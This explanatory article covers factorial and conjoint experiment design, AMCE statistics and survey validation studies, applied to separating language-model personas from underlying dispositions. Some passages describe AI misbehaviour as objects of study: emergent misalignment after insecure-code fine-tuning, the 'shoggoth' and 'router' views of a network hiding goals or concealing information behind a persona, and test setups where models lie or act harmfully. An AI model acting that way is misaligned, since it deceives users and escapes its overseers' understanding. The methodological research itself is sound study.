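# Separating persona effects from underlying model dispositions with factorial and conjoint experiments

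## What is being separated, and how a factorial experiment separates it

A factorial experiment varies several features of a situation independently, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each one. Market researchers and sociologists built survey versions in the 1970s to learn which features of a product or a person sway people's judgements. Researchers now run such experiments on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Suppose a model lies to a customer during a test. The prompt may have given it a dishonest character to play, the task may have read like a game, or some detail of the story may have made lying look sensible. Training may also have left the model with a tendency to lie. A single test cannot show which of these caused the lie, so researchers use a factorial experiment to separate them.

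### How a model comes to have a persona

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict how documents continue, using a large collection of books, web pages, code and forum threads. The network saved at the end of this stage is called the pretrained checkpoint. It will continue a recipe or a courtroom scene, but it may well follow a question with three more questions, because some documents are lists of questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

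A deployed model's input often begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions from whoever runs the application. The system prompt may set rules, supply facts, or assign a persona, which is an identity or character such as a pirate, a tax adviser, or a trader who puts profit before everything. The underlying model is the trained network that produces the responses, whatever the persona.

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the distribution of a model's responses as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $x$ the user's question, $c$ the system prompt and $y$ the response. We can only measure how the parameters behave with some prompt and some question, which is the main difficulty in saying what a model is like "in itself".

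### Three things "the model's own disposition" can mean

Let $B(\theta, c, x)$ be the share of runs in which the model shows a particular behavior, such as lying. "The model's own disposition to lie" could then mean any of three quantities.

They could mean the rate under a reference prompt. The experimenter fixes $c$ at some neutral text, or leaves it out, and reports $B$. This rate is easy to measure and close to what many users encounter. But it depends heavily on the choice of reference, since "You are a helpful assistant" and no system prompt at all may give different rates.

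They could mean the average rate over a stated set of personas and scenarios. If a model lies whether it plays a nurse, a pirate or an accountant, the tendency looks more like a property of the network than if it lies only as the pirate. This meaning is probably the closest to the ordinary sense of a disposition, a tendency that holds across a range of circumstances, provided the range is stated. But an average can hide differences between personas. A rate of 50% may mean that every persona lies half the time, or that half of them always lie and the rest never do.

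Or they could mean the change that a stage of training causes when the prompt and the question are held fixed, $B(\theta_{\text{after}}, c, x) - B(\theta_{\text{before}}, c, x)$. Training stage then becomes another factor in the experiment, as in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), which covers 57 persona attributes on matched checkpoints. This difference gives evidence about where a behaviour came from but doesn't measure how common it is.

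These can differ widely. A model could lie in 2% of runs under a neutral prompt and in 40% of runs averaged over fifty personas, and both figures could be half of what they were before its last round of training. People could correctly call this model honest, fairly dishonest or improved, depending on which of these they meant.

### Why a prompt without a persona still leaves one in place

Deleting the persona from the prompt leaves the default assistant persona, the character that post-training installed, so it doesn't isolate the underlying model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay that the AI developer Anthropic published in February, offers an explanation.

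The essay's argument starts from pretraining. Much of the text that a network learns to predict is by or about people, and predicting it well requires some model of those people. In one example story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Over enough text, it learns to simulate very many characters, which the essay calls personas.

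The persona selection model, stated formally, is roughly Bayesian. Pretraining gives the network a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the "Assistant" who appears in user dialogues, such as that it is kind, that it is rude, or that it is manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, shifting weight toward characters who would have given that reply and away from those who wouldn't have. The result is still a distribution, so the system prompt and conversation can shift it further at runtime.

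One reason to take the account seriously is that it helps explain emergent misalignment. Networks fine-tuned to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests go on to express a wish to harm humans, which has no obvious connection to code. If training selects characters, the link is easier to see, because someone who quietly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general. The account also fits the finding that the broad change does not appear when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, since writing such code on request is no evidence of malice.

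On this view, "no persona" is a level of the persona factor like any other, and its content is whatever post-training put there. Measurements of a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while it writes, support this view. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open-weight models as they played 275 roles. They also ran the models with no system prompt and with four neutral ones, such as an instruction to the model to respond as itself. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most had characters like the consultant and the reviewer at one end and characters like the bard and the ghost nearer the other. The default assistant lay 3% of the range from the extreme on the consultant's side, and somewhere in the middle on the other main directions. The default can therefore be placed on the same dimensions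 as the other roles. For the one model with a public pretrained checkpoint, these dimensions were nearly identical before post-training.

Lu and colleagues also found that post-training ties a model to this region only loosely. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or ones that press the model to reflect on its own workings, tend to move it away from the default. In a long and upsetting scenario, a control model with a neutral prompt may therefore have drifted by the time the behaviour of interest occurs.

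The network may instead have tendencies of its own behind whatever persona it shows. Marks and colleagues describe a spectrum of views on this. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and has goals the mask does not reveal. At the other end, the network is like an operating system, neutral itself, running a simulation in which the assistant is a character and all the goals belong to that character. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) is near this end. It describes the model as a simulator rather than a mind, and looks for stable beliefs, values and traits in personas.

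The "router" view falls between these two, and is less dramatic than the shoggoth and maybe easier to believe. In this view, post-training teaches the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to run, and the mechanism serves a goal that no persona has. For example, a network might be able to simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs through 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, neither persona is lying, but the system still conceals information it has.

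Some evidence suggests that a model's tendencies also affect text outside the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which the *user* announces a coin flip. Heads means that the model gets a probability exercise about dice, and tails means that it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model is completing the user's sentence rather than speaking as the assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The test was itself a small factorial experiment that crossed five tasks the model likes, five it dislikes, and which of the two goes with heads. The preference held across the 50 resulting versions. The pretrained checkpoint of the same model typically gave each side of the coin about 50%.

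So post-training changed the network in a way that affects text outside the assistant's turn, but it is harder to say what the change was. On the shoggoth view, the network has adopted the assistant's preferences as its own, while on the operating system view, the assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Both views predict the same coin-flip results, and the essay does not try to decide between them.

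Looking inside the network has not settled the question either. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*) trained a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the model's activations, to predict which tasks Gemma-3-27B prefers as the default assistant. When the model played an evil persona, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe's scores correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (+0.24). The two personas' preferences differ but seem to depend on some of the same internal representations. If a single agent lay behind every persona, as in the shoggoth picture, one might expect probes trained on different personas to partly reflect that agent's preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which is modest evidence against the shoggoth. Most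 of their personas came from prompts, and on a larger model the probe hardly transferred between the default assistant and a version fine-tuned into a sadist.

Behavioural experiments can measure how far a tendency persists when a model's persona changes, but they cannot directly reveal the disposition underlying the persona.

### Factorial, vignette and conjoint designs

In experimental design, a factor is a feature that the experimenter varies, and its levels are the values it can take. Persona might be a factor with the levels "neutral" and "ruthless". The smallest factorial experiment has two factors with two levels each, and the experimenter collects data in all four combinations.

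The factors must vary independently of one another. If an experimenter tests the ruthless persona only on model B, and only in a scenario about bankruptcy, there is no way to tell which of the three produced the result. Random assignment prevents this by setting the level of each factor at random for each run, so that on average the ruthless runs differ from the neutral ones only in persona. If there are few enough combinations, the experimenter can instead run every one of them equally often.

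A single factor can also combine several changes. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) discusses an experiment on attitudes to immigration in which researchers varied an immigrant's ethnicity in a news article by changing his face, name and country of origin all at once. Nobody can tell which of these changes readers reacted to. Persona prompts often have the same problem. "You are Viktor, a ruthless executive who must save the company this quarter" changes a name, a job and a moral character, and also adds a goal and a deadline. If harmful behaviour goes up, the cause may be the deadline, which is part of the situation rather than the persona. The remedy is to vary each of these elements as a separate factor.

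Two kinds of factorial experiment come from survey research. In a factorial vignette study, respondents react to a short description of a hypothetical situation, called a vignette, and researchers vary its details. In a conjoint experiment, respondents rate or choose between profiles, each of which is a list of randomly drawn attributes. Sociologists developed vignette studies and marketing researchers developed conjoint experiments, and the distinction between the two mostly reflects that history.

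Conjoint designs can have far more combinations of attributes than respondents could ever rate. In one experiment that Hainmueller and colleagues report, Americans saw pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with eight attributes, including religion, income, age and military service. These attributes allowed 186,624 possible candidates, and the 311 respondents rated 3,466 of them, less than 2%. The effect of each attribute can still be estimated, because the analysis doesn't need repeated ratings of the same candidate. For military service, it compares all the rated candidates who served with all those who did not, and randomization balances the other attributes between the two groups on average.

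These experiments estimate main effects and interactions. A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the others. An interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect depends on the level of another. *Back in Style* (2026), a study of language models that simulate users, crosses two ways of writing a persona, as an archetype or as a definition, with the model that plays it. The main effect of the writing measures how much fidelity is lost with a thin description. The main effect of the model shows whether newer or harder-thinking models are easier to steer, and the interaction shows whether the richer description improves fidelity more in the stronger models.

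With human respondents, the analysis also assumes that answers don't depend on which profiles people saw earlier or which profile was on the left. With language models, the experimenter can prevent carryover from earlier profiles by starting every run in a fresh conversation. Order still matters, so Gilg and colleagues randomised which of two tasks came first in each choice. A separate concern is whether answers about hypothetical cases match real conduct, which survey researchers have checked against real votes on citizenship applications.

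### The average marginal component effect

The standard summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. In the notation of Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, the AMCE of level $\ell$ of attribute $j$, compared with a baseline level $\ell_0$, is

$$\tau_{j\ell} = \mathbb{E}_{A_{-j} \sim \pi_{-j}}\left[\bar{Y}(\ell, A_{-j}) - \bar{Y}(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right].$$

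$\bar{Y}$ is the average outcome, for example the probability that respondents choose a profile, or that a model does something harmful. $A_{-j}$ stands for all the attributes other than $j$, and $\pi_{-j}$ for the frequencies with which their combinations occur. For each combination of the other attributes, the formula subtracts the average outcome with attribute $j$ at $\ell_0$ from the average outcome with it at $\ell$. It then averages these differences, weighting each combination by its frequency under $\pi_{-j}$.

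Nobody can carry that out literally with 186,624 candidates. But if the experimenter draws each attribute independently, the AMCE equals a difference between two plain averages:

$$\tau_{j\ell} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A_j = \ell] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid A_j = \ell_0].$$

Independence means that the other attributes have the same distribution in both groups, so they do not confound the comparison. Molitor and colleagues stress that this holds even when the attributes interact in complicated ways. The AMCE averages over these interactions without assuming they are absent, but it does not show them. To see an interaction, one computes the AMCE of one attribute separately at each level of another and takes the difference.

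The plain comparison gives an effect but not its margin of error. Answers from the same person resemble one another, and Molitor and colleagues note that treating them as independent will generally understate the uncertainty. Repeated runs of a language model on the same vignette raise a similar problem, which is easy to overlook. A thousand runs estimate the rate for that vignette very precisely, but they still provide evidence from only one vignette of its kind.

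The AMCE also depends on $\pi_{-j}$, the profile distribution, which the researcher has to choose. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed the conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% gave every level equal weight, though real profiles are seldom distributed that way. They reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which being a woman made almost no difference to support for a congressional candidate (−0.09 percentage points). Equal weights had made two thirds of the imaginary Republicans neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with three of 296 actual Republican legislators. When the same respondents' answers were reweighted to match the real Congress, women were at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats.

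### Two models and two personas

In a small invented example, an experimenter gives two models, A and B, an opportunity to do something harmful, first with a neutral prompt and then with a ruthless persona, and measures the share of runs in which each model takes it.

| | Neutral prompt | Ruthless persona | Effect of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Model B | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
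| Gap between B and A | 10 points | 50 points | 40 points |

The ruthless persona adds 20 points in model A and 60 in model B, so its main effect is the average, 40 points. Model B is 10 points worse than model A under the neutral prompt and 50 points worse under the ruthless persona, so the main effect of the model is 30 points. The interaction is the difference between the persona's effects in the two models, which is 40 points. This is as large as the persona's main effect, and the average of 40 points does not describe the persona's effect in either model.

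Researchers often go a step further and ask what share of the variation each factor accounts for. The overall rate is 35%. Neutral runs average 15% and ruthless runs 55%, so persona moves the rate 20 points to either side of 35, and squaring that gives 400. The models average 20% and 50%, which is 15 points to either side, or 225 squared. If the two shifts simply added up, model A under the neutral prompt would come out at 35 − 20 − 15 = 0%, and the real figure is 10%. Each of the other three cells also misses its prediction by 10 points, in one direction or the other, so the interaction contributes 100. The total is 725. Persona therefore has 55% of the variation, the model 31% and the interaction 14%. (The interaction's share looks small for an effect of 40 points because a difference between two differences spreads over four cells, at 10 points each.)

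Suppose that 90% of actual use is of model A. The average persona effect that users are exposed to is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 24 points, rather than 40. De la Cuesta and colleagues made the same adjustment for Congress. They show algebraically that the weighted and unweighted effects differ only if the factor of interest interacts with the others and the real frequencies differ from the experiment's. If the persona had added the same number of points in both models, reweighting the models would not have changed its average effect.

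The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Many studies use log odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. On that scale, a move from 10% to 30% is about as large as a move from 20% to 49%, since each multiplies the odds by roughly 3.9. If the ruthless persona had raised model B's rate only to 49%, an analyst using percentage points would report an interaction of 9 points, while one using log odds would report almost none. In the original example, the persona multiplies model B's odds by 16, so there is an interaction on both scales.

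### Why a variance share is not a constant of the model

Next, the experimenter replaces the ruthless persona with a merely competitive one that has half the effect in each model. The neutral prompt and the models stay the same.

| | Ruthless persona | Milder persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, neutral prompt to persona | 10% to 30% | 10% to 20% |
| Model B, neutral prompt to persona | 20% to 80% | 20% to 50% |
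| Average effect of the persona | 40 points | 20 points |
| Average effect of the model | 30 points | 20 points |
| Persona's share of the variation | 55% | 44% |
| Model's share | 31% | 44% |
| Interaction's share | 14% | 11% |

The model's share rose from 31% to 44% because the experimenter wrote a weaker prompt. The models did not change, and the average effect of the model fell from 30 points to 20. Someone who read only the shares might wrongly conclude that the second experiment had found models with stronger characters of their own.

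Of the three meanings of disposition, only the rate under a reference prompt is the same in both experiments, at 10% for model A and 20% for model B. The average over personas drops from 20% to 15% for A and from 50% to 35% for B because the set of personas is different. If model B were model A after further training, the change due to training would be 10 points under the neutral prompt in both experiments, but 50 points under the ruthless persona and 30 under the milder one.

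The levels can also mislead in the other direction. A persona's share will be close to zero if the models ignore the persona, but it can also be close to zero if the personas come across clearly and don't affect the behaviour in question. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) raises this concern about its own comparison, and checks whether a classifier can identify from the text which persona a model was playing. Without such a check, a small persona share is hard to interpret.

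The shares also depend on which variation the analyst counts. Those above divide up only the differences between four average rates. But each run is either harmful or not, and the outcome varies from run to run even when the model and persona are fixed. If the analyst counts that variation too, it makes up 68% of the total in the experiment with the ruthless persona, and the persona's share falls from 55% to 18%, the model's from 31% to 10%, and the interaction's from 14% to 4%. Both calculations are correct and published studies use both, so a persona share of 18% in one paper and 55% in another may reflect the same behaviour.

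A variance share describes one experiment, with its particular models, personas and way of counting. It can still be useful within that experiment, for instance to see which of a dozen factors deserves a closer look. Applying it to other models or personas requires an argument that the levels are comparable. The rates in the individual cells are easier to reuse, because a reader who has all four can change the weights, or drop a persona that seems far-fetched, and recalculate the shares.

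## Swiss citizenship votes: survey experiments checked against real decisions

The statistician Ronald Fisher developed factorial experiments for crop trials in the 1920s, and the sociologist Peter Rossi adapted them for surveys as vignette studies in the 1970s. In 2014 Hainmueller and colleagues gave conjoint experiments a firmer statistical basis with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). But respondents in these surveys judge hypothetical cases, and they may accept an immigrant whom they would vote against in a real decision.

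*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) checked survey experiments against real votes on Swiss citizenship. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant, including age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, and then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. The researchers therefore knew what voters had read about each applicant and how they had voted.

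Applicants' country of origin mattered far more than anything else in these votes. Rejection rates for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The rate was about 3 points lower for highly educated applicants than for those with little education, while sex, age and years lived in Switzerland made almost no difference.

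### Five designs compared with the votes

In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. They built imaginary applicants from seven attributes, in the same order as on the leaflets, and randomly assigned each respondent to one of five designs:

- **Single vignette.** A short paragraph describes one applicant, whom the respondent accepts or rejects. This is the closest to the leaflets.
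- **Paired vignette.** Two such paragraphs appear one below the other, and the respondent accepts or rejects each applicant.
- **Single conjoint.** A table like a CV lists one applicant's attributes.
- **Paired conjoint.** The table shows two applicants side by side, and the respondent accepts or rejects each.
- **Forced choice.** The table is the same as in the paired conjoint, but the respondent must pick one of the two.

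Each respondent completed ten screens. The main analysis covers people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the referendums. The researchers later repeated the forced-choice design with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

| Design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with predictions from the votes | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
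| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | – |

The errors are the differences between the survey and the votes in 21 attribute effects. For the correlation, the researchers predicted the actual applicants' rejection rates from each survey's estimates and compared these with predictions based on the votes.

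The average errors make the designs look more alike than they were. Most attributes hardly mattered in the votes, so a survey that showed no effects would still be right about most of them. The four large origin effects (Turkey and three parts of the former Yugoslavia) would add only about 3 points to its average error. The single vignette came close to this, since none of its origin effects was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the single conjoint, Croatians did as well as the Dutch.

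The paired conjoint almost exactly reproduced the origin penalty, even though respondents had an obvious reason to hide discrimination from a researcher and more than ten years had passed since the votes. Forced choice also reproduced the penalty, but it overestimated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points. The paired vignette underestimated the origin penalty by 5 to 8 points.

None of the designs predicted the overall level of rejection well. The paired conjoint estimates implied that voters would reject about 21% of the actual applicants, but the real figure was 37%. So a survey can estimate roughly how much an attribute matters even if its estimate of the overall rejection rate is far off.

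The university sample did worst, showing no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalties of 10 points for Germans and 8 for Austrians. The same design had worked fairly well with voters, so the difference presumably comes from who answered.

### Why pairs may have done better

Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that showing profiles in pairs made respondents pay more attention. Some people answer surveys with as little effort as possible, which here could mean accepting everyone. Such answers pull every attribute's effect toward zero. The paired conjoint had the smallest share of respondents who accepted everyone, and designs with a larger share tended to show smaller origin effects.

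Respondents who saw pairs judged twenty applicants instead of ten, which gave them twice as many chances to reject someone. This may explain part of the gap in the last column. The researchers report that these respondents spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but that is less time per applicant. Attention remains a plausible explanation, though an applicant's origin may simply be easier to notice when someone from elsewhere is in the next column.

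Other comparisons with real life have been less encouraging. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared three survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. Information in the surveys increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, while the announcements had no discernible effect on the public at large. *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?* (Möller and Petzold) describes the results of such validation studies as varying widely. The Swiss study shows that a good match is possible, but it covers only one kind of decision in one country.

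### Profiles that do not match the world

Most conjoint experiments give every level of every attribute equal weight, so rare combinations such as pro-choice Republicans appear too often. The Swiss study is one of the exceptions that de la Cuesta and colleagues list. Their main remedy is to draw profiles at their real-world frequencies. Researchers who don't know how attributes combine can draw each one separately at its real frequency, which gives the right average effect as long as no interaction involves three or more attributes. Researchers interested in one attribute, such as gender, can draw its levels evenly and the other attributes realistically.

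When de la Cuesta and colleagues simulated this last design for the congressional experiment, the disadvantage for Republican women was 1.98 points and the advantage for Democratic women was 5.69. No single attribute explained the difference that realistic profiles made for Democrats. The candidate's party accounted for less than a fifth of that difference, so correcting party alone would have left most of it uncorrected.

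Researchers can also reweight answers they already have, but they lose precision. With weights $w_i$, the effective number of answers is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If half of 1,000 answers get a weight of 1.8 and the other half 0.2, they give about as much information as 610 equally weighted answers. Sometimes there is no real population to match, as with most sets of personas for a language model. In that case, De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend calculating the effect under several distributions that matter for the question, to see whether the conclusion changes.

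### Attributes that suggest other attributes

Changing even one word can alter more than one belief. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. A random half read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. Respondents then said whether they would support attacking it and answered questions about features the basic story did not mention, such as its region, wealth and main religion.

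If the word "democracy" changed only beliefs about the form of government, the two groups should have given the same answers about everything else. Dafoe and colleagues call this condition information equivalence. It failed for all ten background features they asked about. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States, as real democracies often are. Lower support for an attack might therefore reflect any of these beliefs.

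They tried three remedies:

- Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country did little.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but not on region, religion or race.
- A story in which chance decided the form of government worked best. A gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy, who either survives, or dies and is followed by a military dictatorship. Since luck decided the outcome, it tells the reader little about the country's wealth or religion.

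Support for an attack was lower for democracies in every version, so the original conclusion held. But the remedy can fail. In an experiment on subsidised childcare, a lottery decided which employees got a place, yet winners and losers still imagined somewhat different firms. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that losers may have inferred that there were very few places. A conjoint experiment elaborates on the second remedy by stating many attributes at once. It helps with the attributes it lists, but a very long list may produce profiles that nobody finds believable.

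This problem is harder to spot than when a prompt openly changes a name, a job and a deadline together. "You are a ruthless executive" states one trait, but a model may also infer that it is in a thriller. Asking the model to describe the situation, in separate runs, would be equivalent to the questions about region and religion.

### Interactions behind an average

The usual measure of an interaction depends on the baseline, the combination with which the researcher compares the others. In the invented example of two models and two personas, if the baseline is model A with the neutral prompt, the researcher attributes the whole 40-point interaction to model B with the ruthless persona, as extra harm. If the baseline is model A with the ruthless persona, the researcher attributes it to model B with the neutral prompt, as 40 points less harm than expected, even though the rates are the same.

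To avoid this, Egami and Imai (2019) propose the average marginal interaction effect in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*. It compares how far each combination is from the prediction obtained by adding the main effects. In the example, model B is 10 points above its prediction with the ruthless persona and 10 points below it with the neutral prompt. The difference is 20 points regardless of the baseline.

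The number of possible combinations is a harder problem. Egami and Imai's talk *Causal Interaction in High Dimension* (2015) uses an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each judged five pairs of immigrants. This gives 13,960 profiles, but there are more than a million possible combinations. Even origin and profession alone, with 10 and 11 levels, leave only about 127 profiles per combination. Their method therefore merges levels whose effects look alike, such as ages 36, 44 and 52. This makes estimates more precise but risks merging levels that do differ.

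### The AMCE and what a majority wants

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) show in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that an AMCE can point the opposite way from the majority's preference, because it is an average that reflects both how many people prefer something and how much it affects their choices.

Suppose five voters choose between candidates who differ in gender and in one policy, X or Y. All five prefer X. Three of them look at policy first and, if it is the same, prefer a woman. The other two always choose a man over a woman, and look at policy only when the candidates' gender is the same. The rankings are:

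- Three voters: woman with X, man with X, woman with Y, man with Y.
- Two voters: man with X, man with Y, woman with X, woman with Y.

Each place higher in a voter's ranking raises a candidate's chance of being chosen over a randomly drawn opponent by 25 percentage points. Being a woman moves a candidate up one place for three of the five voters and down two places for the other two. The AMCE is therefore (3 × 25 − 2 × 50) / 5 = −5 percentage points, even though three of the five voters prefer a woman to an otherwise identical man.

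A reply, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*, defends the AMCE as the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected vote share. It points out that real elections almost never offer two candidates who differ in only one attribute. In the example, women do get fewer votes on average, even though they win three of the four possible contests against men, because they win those by three votes to two and lose the fourth by five to nothing. The reply treats the chance of winning as a separate quantity and proposes ways to estimate it from conjoint data.

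Both sides seem to be right about the mathematics, and they disagree mainly about which question researchers mean to ask. The same ambiguity arises when a persona makes a model slightly more honest in most scenarios and much less honest in a few. The average effect could then be negative even though the persona usually increases honesty.

### Inconsistent answers

*Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated eight published conjoint studies with new respondents. After five choices, respondents saw the first pair again with left and right swapped. On average, 77% chose the same profile, about halfway between random choice (50%) and perfect consistency. In a separate survey repeated after a week, respondents gave the same answer 79.5% of the time for conjoint choices and between 86.7% and 97.4% of the time for ordinary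 questions on similar topics.

Their correction assumes that each person has a fixed preference and reports the wrong choice with probability $\tau$. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

$$r = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad 1 - 2\tau = \sqrt{2r - 1}.$$

Errors shrink the AMCE by a factor of $1 - 2\tau$, so dividing the observed AMCE by $1 - 2\tau$ corrects for them. With 75% agreement, $\tau$ is about 0.15, and an observed effect of 10 points becomes about 14 after correction.

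The correction matters most for comparisons between groups, since some groups answer less consistently than others. Suppose an attribute has an observed effect of 12 points in a group with 90% agreement and 10 points in a group with 70%. The corrected effects are about 13 and 16, so the order reverses. When Clayton and colleagues recalculated differences between groups, about 5% changed sign.

The assumption of a fixed preference is debatable. Someone who hardly cares which profile wins may choose differently the second time without making a mistake. The correction could also move the Swiss estimates further from the real votes. If Swiss respondents were as inconsistent as the American ones, it would raise an origin penalty of 17 points to about 23. Voters presumably make errors in the polling booth too, so a corrected estimate may be a better measure of what people want but a worse predictor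 of what they do.

### What is missing for language models

Researchers studying language models can use most of these remedies, but they seldom have real decisions, like the Swiss referendums, to check their results against. Making a test scenario closely resemble real use does not replace that check. The single vignette looked most like the leaflets, yet it predicted worst of the five designs tested on voters.

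Hainmueller and colleagues explain that such benchmarks are rare even for people, because researchers can often see whom voters elect or what customers buy, but not everything those people knew when they chose. That information is easier to get for a deployed language model, in principle, because logs can record all the text it received. But the companies that run the models control most of those logs, and nobody assigns personas to real conversations at random. Ruthless characters probably appear mostly in games and fiction, so comparing ruthless and neutral conversations would mix the effect of the persona with that of the task. Serious harms may also be too rare in ordinary use to show which of a dozen features contributed to them.

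## The Moral Machine dilemmas answered under assigned personas

Dilemmas about whom a driverless car should kill have no benchmark like the Swiss referendums, because there is no record of real cases. But human answers are available from the Moral Machine, an online game in which 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices about cars whose brakes had failed. Awad and co-authors published the results in 2018.

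Each dilemma has two possible outcomes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) gives an example in which a car can either continue through a pedestrian crossing and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The game varies nine factors across dilemmas: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether the pedestrians are obeying the law, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve. This makes the game a conjoint experiment in which the two groups are the profiles and the respondent chooses which one to spare.

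An AMCE summarises how much a factor matters. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) explains that the human AMCE of 0.49 for age means players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, averaging over all other factors. If every dilemma about age sets a younger group against an older one, and the younger group survives in a share $p$ of them, then $p - (1 - p) = 0.49$, so $p$ is about 75%. The strength of such preferences varies between countries. Among 130 countries, Japanese players had the weakest preference for sparing the larger group, but their AMCE was still 0.374.

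*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) turned the game into text prompts that describe both outcomes and ask for "Case 1" or "Case 2". Most of the models agreed with people about sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) repeated the test on 75 model configurations without assigning personas. It measured the distance between each configuration's nine AMCEs and the human ones. A tenfold increase in model size reduced that distance by about 21%, and models that reason at length before answering were closer to people. Size explained about half of the variation, so models differ a good deal in how closely they match people even when all of them answer as the default assistant.

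### Attributes of the victims and of the decider

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, added the persona as a second kind of factor. They put 10,000 dilemmas to GPT-4o and other models under personas based on seven attributes from the original game's survey of its players: age, gender, culture, religion, politics, income and education. Age can now describe either a pedestrian in front of the car or the persona deciding whether that pedestrian lives.

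Exactly one of the two groups in each Moral Machine dilemma survives, so every persona spares half of the groups. Persona therefore has no main effect on whether a group survives. It can only interact with the groups' attributes, changing how much they affect survival.

To measure how far apart two personas are, one can take the AMCE of each factor under persona $p$, subtract the AMCE under persona $q$, and combine the differences as in Pythagoras's theorem:

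$$D(p, q) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{9} \left(\tau_j(p) - \tau_j(q)\right)^2}.$$

Every term in the sum is the interaction of persona with one attribute of the victims.

Political personas changed the models' decisions the most. In GPT-4o, the opposing political personas were 0.48 apart, and the preference about social status reversed between them. Kim and colleagues plot the AMCEs without listing exact values, but the distance sets a limit, because no single AMCE can differ by more than the total. The table shows the largest reversal that is equally strong in both directions:

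| | One political persona | The opposing persona |
|---|---|---|
| Spares the higher-status group | 62% | 38% |
| Spares the lower-status group | 38% | 62% |
| AMCE of higher status | +0.24 | −0.24 |
| Average over both groups | 50% | 50% |

The actual reversal is smaller if the personas also disagree about anything else. An analyst who averaged over the two personas in the table would get an AMCE of zero and might conclude that social status doesn't affect GPT-4o's choices, although it does under both personas.

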